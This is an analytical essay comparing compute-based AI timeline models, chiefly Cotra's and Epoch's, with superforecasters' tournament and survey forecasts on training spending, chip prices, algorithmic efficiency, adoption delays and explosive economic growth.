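A tenfold rise in a little over three years means that costs doubled about once a year. Cotra forecast a doubling every 2.5 years and the superforecasters one every 8.4 years, so Cotra's growth rate was closer. Only a year and a half of this growth falls in the period she was forecasting, however, and she expected spending growth to slow as it approached the limits of what companies could pay. If costs keep doubling every year, the largest run will cost about $10 billion by the end of 2030, which is what the AI experts forecast before the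 discussions persuaded them to lower their figure.

### Chip prices and the outdated data

In question 47, FRI asked for the lowest price of one GFLOPS (a billion operations per second) on a widely used processor. The superforecasters' median for 2024 converts to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, less than a fifth of Cotra's figure for 2025. Their median was higher than the 4 × 10¹⁷ in Cotra's original 2020 model, a figure she raised almost tenfold after correcting her hardware estimates.

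The wording explains part of the gap. FRI specified a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay two to three times less. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the difference, but it seems to explain closer to half. Cotra's figure is 5.4 times higher, and adjusting for the discount still leaves a gap of 1.8 to 2.7 times. The extra year before Cotra's date accounts for another factor of about 1.3.

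Some of the remaining difference was due to mistakes. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, which made its forecast faulty "for all dates and percentiles". Many had relied on a Wikipedia article cited in the question's description. The article was out of date, and even after an update it omitted Nvidia's specialised AI hardware, such as the H100 chip. As a result, most of the team forecast prices that were worse than those already available. A second team complained of erroneous inputs and a small pool of forecasters who offered few arguments.

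It is hard to tell how far this mistake moved the group's median, since only one team counted the people affected. Its effect on the 4.1-year halving time is also unclear. Forecasters who multiplied a wrong starting price by a sensible rate of improvement would still have got the rate right. If they estimated the 2050 price separately, a correct starting price would make their implied progress even slower. Prices would take about seven years to halve, starting from the 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar that Epoch AI estimated for 2023.

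The teams' main argument about the rate itself was that progress had slowed since about 2010 and that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, was faltering. One team cited a report by the engineering association IEEE on the obstacles ahead. Others mentioned physical limits, a possible war over Taiwan, scarce minerals and low demand for more efficient chips. One team thought designers might improve memory instead of increasing operations per second, so that FLOP per dollar would stop being a useful measure.

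Cotra thought the recent, slower trend was probably more informative than the older, faster one. But the older trend had lasted much longer and held through several changes in hardware, so she was unwilling to extrapolate from ten slow years over many decades. She also expected designing chips for deep learning to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold. More efficient communication between processors and memory would provide a factor of three, and less precise arithmetic a factor of two.

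The superforecasters were not asked about such gains, but the gains could account for much of the difference. FLOP per dollar doubles ten times by 2050 at Cotra's rate and about six times at theirs. A sixfold gain is 2.6 doublings, which would cover up to two thirds of that gap of about four doublings, although part of the gain should have arrived before 2025. Hadshar attributes the long-run difference mostly to Cotra's greater confidence in new technologies such as optical computing. Some teams also considered these technologies but gave them less weight.

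Epoch AI's 2023 estimate was well outside the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2024 and had also passed Cotra's forecast for 2025. Epoch AI found that the best chips were improving by a factor of ten per decade, which halves the price about every three years. That rate is between the two forecasts, somewhat closer to Cotra's. Nobody can yet check the part of the disagreement that depends on optical computing.

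### Algorithmic efficiency

FRI used a narrow measure of algorithmic progress for question 48. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet achieved a large improvement on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute, and FRI asked how large this factor would be at the end of 2024 and 2030.

One team extrapolated from a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over seven years. At that rate, efficiency would improve 8.7-fold (44^(4/7)) in four years and 222-fold in ten. Counting from 2020 and including the original 44-fold gain, the total improvement would be 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. Forecasters at or below the median assumed slower progress.

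Some of their reasons concerned how efficiency was measured. One team found that nobody had submitted an entry to OpenAI's public table of results. If researchers had stopped trying to match AlexNet with less compute, the recorded factor might never rise again, even while they made great progress on larger models. Other forecasters thought that learning to classify images must require some minimum amount of compute, or that developers would care more about accuracy than efficiency. One team could not choose between stagnation and further exponential growth and concluded that "no one seems to know".

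Cotra started from the same ImageNet study but assumed slower progress towards a transformative system, which might depend on separate advances in vision, language and movement. The halving time of 1.6 years therefore does not mean the superforecasters expected faster progress towards AGI than Cotra did.

Hadshar tested the effect of applying a similar adjustment to the superforecasters' answer. Cotra's shortest final estimate was 24 months, and Hadshar guessed that it started from a trend of about 14 months, an adjustment by a factor of 1.7. The same adjustment raises the superforecasters' answer to 2.7 years, in the middle of Cotra's range, so the superforecasters and Cotra probably disagreed little about algorithmic efficiency.

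The superforecasters and the compute-based models of Cotra and Davidson all greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. An Epoch AI study published in December 2022, after the tournament, found that the compute needed for image classification had halved about every nine months. For AI more broadly, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives Epoch AI's figure of a threefold efficiency gain each year from 2020 to 2025, a halving time of seven or eight months. The superforecasters' unadjusted rate of improvement was 54% a year. Hadshar's adjustment lowers it to 29%, almost exactly what Cotra and Davidson had assumed.

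Cotra's reason for slowing the trend now looks mistaken, but it was reasonable in 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who reviewed Hadshar's comparison, had argued for speeding the trend up, because measuring efficiency on an existing test leaves out improvements that give AI systems new abilities. Hadshar thought Cotra's consideration probably mattered more, but the later finding that progress is faster at the frontier supports Kokotajlo's view.

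### Kokotajlo's criticism and Hadshar's judgement

Kokotajlo criticized the spending forecasts much more harshly. He wrote that even the most aggressive superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost only $70 million in 2025, and expected that figure to take more than six years to double, reaching $140 million in 2032. He wondered whether they had heard how much GPT-4 had cost or how much Microsoft was investing in OpenAI.

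Josh Rosenberg of FRI pointed out that these figures were wrong. Kokotajlo had applied the superforecasters' average growth rate for 2024–2050 to the first few years, when they expected faster growth. Their 95th percentile for 2030 was $250 million. Kokotajlo apologised and called his frustration "a bit overblown", but he still thought $250 million was too low. He noted that the median of $100 million was not much more than the most expensive training run had already cost.

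The label "most aggressive" was also misunderstood. It refers to the upper end of a typical superforecaster's range, not to the highest individual forecast in the group. McCluskey, for example, had forecast $12 billion for 2030. The corrected criticism is that a typical superforecaster gave only about a 5% chance that a training run would cost more than $250 million by 2030, and the largest run had probably passed that by mid-2026.

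Another commenter defended the superforecasters by pointing out that they had made these forecasts in the summer of 2022, when ChatGPT did not exist, Microsoft had not yet made its largest investment in OpenAI, and there was little reliable information about GPT-4. The commenter thought the forecasts were low but not ridiculous. Kokotajlo answered that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as compute, and that many people had seen GPT-3 as a success for scaling.

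The timing is a fair excuse for the 2024 median, since a single secret project could explain how far it was too low, but it is a weaker excuse for the 2050 median. The 2019 deal did not show that a $500 million run was coming soon, because OpenAI could have split that compute between many experiments. But the superforecasters' median for the largest experiment in 2050 was only about $300 million, less than the value of the compute that one company had already provided to OpenAI.

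Hadshar published a personal assessment of each input, based on the two sides' arguments, and warned of possible bias from having worked with FRI since November 2022.

| Input | Hadshar's estimate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2025 | $650 million | Cotra a bit too high, superforecasters much too low |
| Years for spending to double | 3 | Closer to Cotra |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | Both too low, Cotra closer |
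| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.6 | Closer to Cotra |
| Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 1.3–2.3 | Closer to the superforecasters |

Hadshar's figure of $650 million is the midpoint between Cotra's conservative forecast of $300 million and main forecast of $1 billion. Hadshar was unwilling to rely on the superforecasters' long-range figures for spending and chips because they had made errors about the near future. But Hadshar still thought Cotra forecast slightly too much growth in spending, because governments might never fund an AI project on the scale of Apollo and perhaps no company would become rich enough to spend 1% of GDP by itself.

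Hadshar shortened Cotra's halving times for algorithmic progress by about 35%, mainly because of the newer image-classification study. The change was in the right direction, but Epoch AI later measured a threefold annual gain, which implies a halving time less than half as long as Hadshar's shortest.

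## Expected delays in building and adopting AI

A developer that can afford enough compute may still be unable to train an AI system if a government forbids the training run or a war cuts off the supply of chips. Once the system exists, businesses may take decades to put it to work. Compute models leave out both kinds of delay unless the modeller adds them. The XPT teams wrote mostly about interruptions to development. Slow adoption matters for forecasts about the economy. The superforecasters' numbers for those forecasts are available, but few of their reasons are.

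### Interruptions to development

One team, forecasting the largest AI experiment, allowed for legislation or public pushback if people came to fear that AI threatened humanity. Another, forecasting advanced AI, considered the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. A third pointed out that war could halt progress but also start an arms race that sped it up.

Hadshar also lists economic downturns among the reasons for later dates, but the passage quoted in support mentions only existential risks, slow science, unknown theoretical obstacles and the difficulty of convincing Bostrom. The team that thought the days of "easy money" might be over is better evidence that forecasters had a downturn in mind.

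One team expected attackers to slow the development of AGI and at times reverse it. It named hostile states, protesters, criminals and cryptocurrency miners who want the computing power. They might poison the training data or sabotage a server farm, and AI systems might attack one another. This argument came up under the questions on AI catastrophe, not those on dates. It applies most strongly to systems already valuable enough to attack, whose owners can afford to defend them.

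Another team thought that if Bostrom had not affirmed AGI by 2050, the most likely reason would be an unrelated catastrophe that set humanity back by years or decades. That comment accompanied forecasts of 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050, the second of which gives no chance to such a delay. People who mentioned a possible delay did not necessarily give late dates.

Uncertain interruptions move a median less than one might expect. Let P(t) be the probability of AGI by year t if nothing interrupts development. If there is a chance q of an interruption that delays every date by d years, the probability becomes

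(1 − q) × P(t) + q × P(t − d)

A delay of d years with probability q moves the median by about q × d years where P(t) rises in roughly a straight line. For example, a one in three chance of a ten-year delay adds a little over three years. A 5% chance that AI research ends permanently would move the median of Cotra's 2020 model from 2056 to about 2060.

It would take roughly a 50% chance of a 26-year halt, starting almost immediately, to bring Cotra's 2020 curve near the superforecasters' forecasts of when Bostrom would say AGI exists. The adjusted curve would give about 23% by 2050 and 70% by 2100. None of the passages Hadshar quotes describes an interruption that likely and that long. These arguments can plausibly explain a few years of the gap between 2040 and 2060, but probably not most of it.

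Some of the same events may already be part of the forecasts of spending and chip prices. A recession reduces what developers spend, and a war over Taiwan would raise the price of chips, so both are objections to premise 2. A law against large training runs is an objection to premise 4, because developers could afford the compute but could not use it. A forecaster who has already lowered the spending forecast to allow for a recession would count that recession twice by adding a further delay for it.

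Cotra expected her model's short-run probabilities to be too high because of obstacles such as regulation. She expected its long-run probabilities to be too low because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path to TAI by then. For dates 10 to 50 years ahead, she was unsure which effect would be larger, so she did not adjust the model's output. She therefore assumed no net delay between 2030 and 2070, the period in which her dates and the superforecasters' differ most.

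### Which forecasts depend on adoption

The forecasts have different targets, and only some of them require anyone to use the AI system widely.

| Target | What has to happen | Would slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | A developer trains and tests the system, and the public learns of it | No |
| Bostrom AGI | Bostrom says that AGI exists | Only if he waits to see economic effects |
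| Survey AGI | AI becomes a cheap, full substitute for human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly | Not if AI could do the work, even if few employers used it |
| Survey TAI | World output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak | Yes |
| Cotra's TAI | Software changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Yes |

Slow adoption therefore cannot explain why the superforecasters' median for advanced AI was as late as 2060. If anything, it makes their disagreement with Cotra larger. For example, if Cotra's 2040 is the date of the transformation and the economy needs ten years to change after the system exists, the system has to exist by 2030, 30 years before the superforecasters expected advanced AI.

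Expected delays in adoption could help explain why superforecasters gave survey AGI a 13% chance by 2070 but survey TAI only 3.75%. Their TAI figure is 29% of their AGI figure, compared with 64% for all experts and 75% for AI experts. These ratios of medians are rough, but the differences are large enough to suggest that superforecasters were much less convinced than experts that AGI would produce extreme growth.

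The superforecasters may have been thinking of slow adoption, but this is an inference from these numbers. Hadshar's list of arguments for later dates does not include slow adoption by businesses. The sceptics' comparison with the internet does not specify whether slow adoption was what limited the internet's effect on GDP.

A simple time lag also doesn't explain the forecasts well. If AGI had a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 and businesses needed up to 30 years to adopt it, the chance of a year of growth above 15% by 2100 should be about 13% or more. Superforecasters put it at 3% in the survey and 2.75% in the tournament, where they also gave about a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100. They must have thought that AGI would probably not cause such a year this century because its effects would be too small or spread over too many years.

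### How growth models treat bottlenecks

Economists call growth of about ten times the recent rate "explosive". In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set the threshold at 30% a year, twice that for survey TAI, and reviewed the arguments for and against reaching it. Their main argument in favour is that if AI can do workers' jobs, investment can increase labour as well as machinery. Investment can't quickly produce more adult workers, but it could produce more AI to do their work, and the extra output could pay for still more.

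In one of their models, output is

Y = A × Kᵝ

where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, which includes AI workers. Research raises A, although new ideas become harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if β plus the return to research is more than 1. US data put the return to research at about 0.32, so β has to exceed only 0.68. In other words, doubling the machines and AI workers must raise output by at least 60%.

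A second model has no technological progress. In it, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of income that people save and invest. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at $15,000, so a savings rate of 20% is enough. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save all their income. Cheaper chips would lower the required savings rate.

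Both models assume that AI can replace people almost everywhere. To allow for bottlenecks, Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that AI cannot cheaply do a share f of tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

where ρ is a negative number, and a lower value means that tasks depend more on one another. If f is 10% and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold. This is a one-time gain, so the growth rate depends on how many years it takes. The table gives the longest period over which the gain could be spread evenly while growth stays at 15% a year, ignoring other sources of growth.

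| Tasks AI cannot do cheaply | Gain if ρ = −1 | Longest period | Gain if ρ = −2 | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100-fold | 33 years | 32-fold | 25 years |
| 25% | 16-fold | 20 years | 8-fold | 15 years |
| 50% | 4-fold | 10 years | 2.8-fold | 7 years |

Slow adoption can therefore prevent survey TAI even if the eventual gain is enormous. Adoption over ten years might be slow enough to prevent it if people still do half of all tasks, but adoption would have to take more than 25 or 33 years if people still do only a tenth.

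The formula relies on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that AI labour on the automated tasks is almost unlimited, although Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The second is that people and machines move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Without that movement, the gain is only f^(1 ÷ ρ). For f = 25% and ρ = −2, the gain falls from eightfold to twofold, and the world would have to adopt AI within five years for growth to reach 15%. Retraining and reorganization therefore affect the size of the gain as well as its timing.

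Erdil and Besiroglu assessed nine arguments against expecting explosive growth. They thought it unlikely that regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, unreliable AI or flawed statistics would prevent it. They thought it very unlikely that the increasing difficulty of research, a preference for human-made goods, the record of earlier technologies or physical limits would do so.

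Erdil and Besiroglu rely partly on history to argue that regulation is unlikely to hold AI back for long. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but smugglers defeated the bans. This is good evidence that a country will struggle to keep a profitable technology from spreading abroad. It is weaker evidence about adoption at home, where governments can require a doctor or judge to approve each decision. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such rules could create bottlenecks but doubt that governments everywhere would keep them for decades.

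Slow automation is a more serious objection. If a 10,000-fold gain took 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year, which is too slow even for survey TAI. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation. They add that the last tasks to be automated matter most, because automating them removes the final bottlenecks. So growth could be modest for decades and very fast at the end.

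Even if each objection to explosive growth is unlikely to hold, there can be a good chance that at least one does. If five objections each had a 15% chance of preventing explosive growth, four each had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance that none would prevent it would be 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to be correlated, which makes that chance higher. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives, and consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. They also warn that their estimate applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

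Davidson's 2021 report on growth for Open Philanthropy found no good economic reason to dismiss TAI this century. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson gave explosive growth about a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. The superforecasters' survey ratio of 29% is close to that, though it is for a lower growth threshold and an earlier date. Their tournament forecasts of 2.75% and 75% give a much lower ratio, about 3.7%. Part of that difference could arise because Bostrom might recognize an AGI that still could not do a large share of jobs.

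### What economists and superforecasters expected in 2026

FRI later asked about capabilities and growth separately, which makes it easier to see where people disagree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Only about 3% of invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, but adjusting for this changed the results little.

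Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. According to the instructions, the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and regulation, social norms or difficulties with integration might delay its use.

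Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance and economists gave it 14%. Respondents then forecast average yearly US GDP growth, first overall and then assuming each scenario occurred.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid scenario (10th–90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
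| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

A typical superforecaster thus gave about a 10% chance that US growth would average more than 7% in the late 2040s, even if AI had surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. These forecasts are for five-year averages in one country, while survey TAI requires only a single year of growth across the world. They still support the interpretation that superforecasters doubt very capable AI would lead to extreme growth, whenever such AI arrives.

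They also suggest that superforecasters' views of AI changed more than their views of the economy. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. In the later survey, superforecasters gave a 12.6% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The two forecasts have different targets, the participants may differ, and the survey asked which of three descriptions fit best. But superforecasters have clearly become more open to early AGI, while their median forecast for economic growth has stayed close to the historical rate.

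The economists' forecasts are hard to reconcile with the growth models. Their rapid scenario produces a US economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050, only 25% larger than the $43.7 trillion they expect overall. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula with ρ at −1, output would rise by 25% if AI could cheaply do only 11% of tasks. Economists must either reject that model or think that 20 years after AI surpasses people at most of the work it is capable of, it will still do very little of that work.

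Economists who expected modest growth despite better AI most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also reports doubts about how quickly companies could build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Some economists noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and climate change, which reduce growth but don't delay AI adoption.

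Economist Kenneth Judd of Stanford University made a similar argument in a poll by the Kent Clark Center. He expected AI to improve growth but thought adoption would be slow because people dislike change and loss of status.

When the superforecasters explained their own growth forecasts in the 2026 study, they relied most on historical trends, which were not a leading reason for any other group, so not all the reasons above should be attributed to them. Someone who extrapolates past growth does not need a theory of adoption, and may simply doubt that any technology can break a trend that continued after electricity and computers arrived.

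Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than from different views about AI progress. Compute models provide little evidence on that question, because premise 4 assumes an answer.

### Signs of adoption so far

Economic data up to early 2026 contain little sign of a break in the growth trend. The US economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, grew by about 1% a year. The computer boom of the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity.

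AI's possible effects on employment are clearest among young workers. In research that Karger and colleagues review, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but these were not clearly linked to whether a company had adopted AI, so changes in demand or in how companies organize work might be responsible. Another study found that the overall mix of occupations had hardly changed.

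One would expect these data if businesses were slow to adopt capable systems, but also if the systems were not yet good enough at ordinary work, so the data don't show which explanation is right. They are even weaker evidence about how quickly businesses would adopt AI that could fully replace a worker, since an employer could use such a system without redesigning each job around its weaknesses.

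### Whether AI could remove the obstacles

Unlike electricity, AI might be able to help with its own adoption, for example by adapting a company's software, training its staff or designing a power plant. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the more powerful intelligence turns out to be, the more easily people will find ways around all kinds of bottlenecks. If AI overcomes one obstacle, the others are less likely to be serious.

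They apply this to investment, which some economists expect to limit growth. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. Explosive growth would require twice that peak, but AI would be helping to build the new factories and equipment. Survey TAI would require the whole world to match China's peak for one year. However, economies that start far behind can copy technology from richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do.

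Some of the respondents who forecast the highest growth in FRI's 2026 study made a similar argument. They expected AI to bring breakthroughs in science, technology and governance that would outweigh demographic and political obstacles.

AI developers also face fewer obstacles than most businesses, because they can use a new system in their own research without persuading customers or regulators. This matters for Cotra's 2022 forecast, because she assumed that automating AI research would be enough to bring the rest of TAI quickly. Automating AI research would speed up the development of better systems even while hospitals and construction companies were slow to use them.

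The argument is strongest for obstacles caused by a shortage of skilled labor for tasks such as integrating software or designing equipment, and weaker for delays that people choose. A legislature can refuse to permit an AI system however capable it is, and people who fear for their jobs may resist the system more as it improves.

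## What the models say when given the tournament's numbers

The superforecasters disagreed with the compute models' numbers as well as their premises. To see how much the numbers mattered, Hadshar and FRI entered the tournament forecasts into Cotra's model and later into Epoch's Direct Approach, leaving the rest of each model unchanged. The gap between each model's new output and the superforecasters' own AGI forecasts roughly measures how much the superforecasters doubted the model itself.

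### Tournament inputs in Cotra's model

With the superforecasters' median forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance that a developer can afford the compute for TAI by 2050, instead of 46%.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
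| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The most aggressive version combines the low end of a typical superforecaster's range for chip prices with the high end for spending and algorithms, and the most conservative version does the reverse. Hadshar treats the two as a 90% interval, though it probably covers more than 90%, because all three inputs would have to be extreme at once to reach either end. Its upper end for 2050 is still 14 percentage points below Cotra's result. Experts' forecasts of the inputs were closer to Cotra's by about an order of magnitude, but they led to dates similar to those from superforecasters' inputs, except that the experts' most aggressive inputs gave 51% by 2050.

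FRI's publications conflict on the median date. The post about this exercise gives about 2090, while Hadshar's overview of the timeline forecasts, published the same month, gives about 2080. The model's probabilities, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, fit 2090 better, because a straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088.

Cotra's 46% also predates her correction of the price of compute, which she had set almost ten times too high. Epoch AI's summary, written three months before that correction, reports nearly the same results. The corrected price would raise the 46%, so the table understates the gap between Cotra and the superforecasters by late 2022.

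### Why the median moves by 40 years

A shift of 40 years is surprising, because the two sets of inputs imply similar overall growth. Cotra's inputs add up to between 1.1 and 1.3 doublings of effective compute a year, depending on the hypothesis. The superforecasters' add up to 1.0, because faster algorithmic progress offsets much of the slower growth in spending and slower fall in chip prices. Their starting point is about 150 times lower than Cotra's with the corrected price, a gap of about seven doublings, or seven years at one doubling a year. It is only 16 times lower than the starting point in the 2020 inputs behind the 46%.

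Most of the missing years come from a limit on algorithmic progress that Epoch AI's summary mentions only briefly. Cotra assumed that better algorithms could eventually cut the compute requirement by at most a factor of 100 under the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, 1,000 under the genome and medium-horizon ones, 10,000 under the long-horizon one and 100,000 under the evolution one. Algorithms provide nearly two thirds of the growth in the superforecasters' version. With the requirement halving every 1.6 years, they reach the hundredfold limit in 11 years and the thousandfold limit in 16. Growth then falls from 1.0 to 0.36 doublings a year, so each doubling still needed takes almost three years instead of one.

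The table applies the affordability calculation to the median requirements of three hypotheses. It uses Cotra's 2020 price of compute, starts in 2025 and assumes that no limit can be exceeded.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Limit on algorithms | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 100-fold | 2038 | 2058 | 2044 |
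| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 1,000-fold | 2045 | 2081 | 2056 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 10,000-fold | 2063 | 2104 | 2067 |

These dates are for single requirements and are not medians for the whole model, but the 36-year shift for medium horizons is close to the published shift of 40 years. Without the limit on algorithms, the medium-horizon shift would be 11 years.

Changing one input at a time in the same calculation shows which inputs matter. Replacing the superforecasters' doubling time for spending with Cotra's moves the medium-horizon date from 2081 to 2056. Using only her halving time for chip prices moves it to 2064, and using only her $1 billion starting cost moves it to 2067. Her rate of algorithmic progress doesn't change the date, because algorithms reach their limit long before 2081 at either rate. These results agree with Hadshar's finding that the growth of spending contributed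 most to the difference and that the fall in chip prices accounted for much of the rest.

Hadshar's adjustment to the algorithm forecast supports the same conclusion. Lengthening the halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years barely changed the model's output, but without a limit on algorithmic progress, it would have delayed the medium-horizon date by about 11 years.

The 2090 median therefore depends partly on Cotra's opinion of how far algorithms can improve. FRI asked about algorithmic efficiency only up to 2030 and never about a limit. Cotra set the limits alongside halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, and someone who expects faster progress might also expect it to go further. But removing the limits altogether would be too generous, because the 2056 date in the last column assumes that algorithms cut the compute requirement more than 500,000-fold, a reduction inferred from a forecast about labelling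 photographs.

Hadshar's personal estimates of the inputs, which are mostly closer to Cotra's, give a 53% chance of TAI by 2050. That is slightly above Cotra's original result, mainly because Hadshar used a much lower price of compute than the 2020 model did. Hadshar had formed no view on how much compute TAI would need, and so did not adopt 53% as a personal forecast.

### Tournament inputs in the Direct Approach

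A month later, Hadshar and FRI repeated the exercise with Epoch's model, which estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws. The superforecasters' inputs moved the median from 2036 to 2065.

| Output | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

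Each figure is an average of five runs because the output varies slightly. The growth of spending again made the largest difference. Under Epoch's defaults, spending grows by 34–91% a year, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply 6–11%. Algorithmic progress made nearly as large a difference. The superforecasters' range was a 1.2- to 1.6-fold gain a year, compared with Epoch's 1.6- to 4.5-fold. They forecast faster progress than Cotra had assumed but slower progress than Epoch had measured by 2023, so their forecast brings the date forward in Cotra's model and delays it in Epoch's.

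The starting cost hardly mattered, because the two figures differed by less than one doubling. Epoch's model also has an input for gains from specialised chips, but no tournament question matched it, so Hadshar kept Epoch's value. If the model had also included the superforecasters' pessimism about chip prices, the median would probably have been later than 2065.

One passage in the same post gives 35% and 46% by 2070, instead of the 53% and 65% in its tables. The lower figures are probably a mistake, because a separate run using only the forecasters who answered the survey gave 54% and 64%.

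### What the inputs leave unexplained

The superforecasters' own survey answers for 2070 were far below both models, even with their inputs.

| Probability by 2070 | Cotra's model | Direct Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Model's original inputs | About 59%* | 76% |
| Superforecasters' inputs | 35% | 53% |
| Survey AGI | 13% | 13% |
| Survey TAI | 3.75% | 3.75% |

*\* Interpolated between the results for 2050 and 2100.*

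In Cotra's model, the superforecasters' inputs account for 24 of the 46 percentage points between the original result and survey AGI. This share depends on the order of the steps. If the remaining doubts about the model's premises were applied first, the inputs would account for only nine points. The inputs multiply the model's probability by about 0.6, and the doubts multiply it by 0.37. In the Direct Approach, the inputs multiply the probability by 0.7 and the doubts by about 0.25. Measured by these multipliers, the doubts matter more than the inputs in both models.

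The drop from the model's 35% to 13% for survey AGI mostly reflects doubts about premises 1 and 3, that known methods are enough and that data will not run short, because survey AGI does not depend on adoption. This drop implies that even if a developer could afford Cotra's requirement by 2070, the superforecasters would give AGI by then only about a 37% chance. The further drop to 3.75% for survey TAI, a factor of 0.29, reflects doubts about premise 4, because survey TAI also requires a year of extreme economic growth. The survey TAI figure is therefore about 0.11 times the model's.

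A higher compute requirement could explain the first of these drops even if the superforecasters had no doubts about known methods. With their inputs, Cotra's model reaches 13% in about 2042. Delaying that by 28 years, to 2070, would take a requirement about a thousand times higher at the slow later growth they forecast.

These ratios are rough because the model and the survey used different definitions and different respondents. Cotra told AXRP that the model estimates when there will be a single system that would transform the world if copied and used everywhere, and that this need not be "full blown AGI". The survey's definition of AGI is more demanding, which explains part of the drop to 13%. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters supplied inputs to the model, while 78 answered the survey. Each ratio therefore divides one group's median by a figure calculated from another group's medians, and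 does not describe any particular person's beliefs. Hadshar reran Cotra's model using only the forecasters who had done both and still got 35% by 2070, but did not publish those forecasters' survey answers separately.

If the comparison instead uses the question about whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the superforecasters were no more sceptical than the model run with their inputs. They gave a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050 and 75% by 2100, while the model gives 20% and 60%. Their median date for advanced AI, 2060, is three decades earlier than the model's.

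Most of the teams doubted that scaling would be enough, which should have put their forecasts below the model's, so the match in 2050 does not show that the superforecasters accepted Cotra's reasoning. They may have expected new methods to make up the difference, or thought that Bostrom would accept a less capable system than Cotra's TAI as AGI. The possibility of new methods would also explain why their forecast passes the model's later in the century. Epoch AI's summary similarly describes training one big model as an unusually brute-force approach, whose date might be a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of TAI.

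The Bostrom question and the survey lead to incompatible accounts of the gap. Slow growth in spending and chips is enough to produce dates as late as the superforecasters' if we use the Bostrom question, but explains less than half the gap in proportional terms if we use the survey. The survey is closer to what Cotra's model forecasts, but the tournament gave forecasters incentives and months of debate.

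### The requirement FRI never asked about

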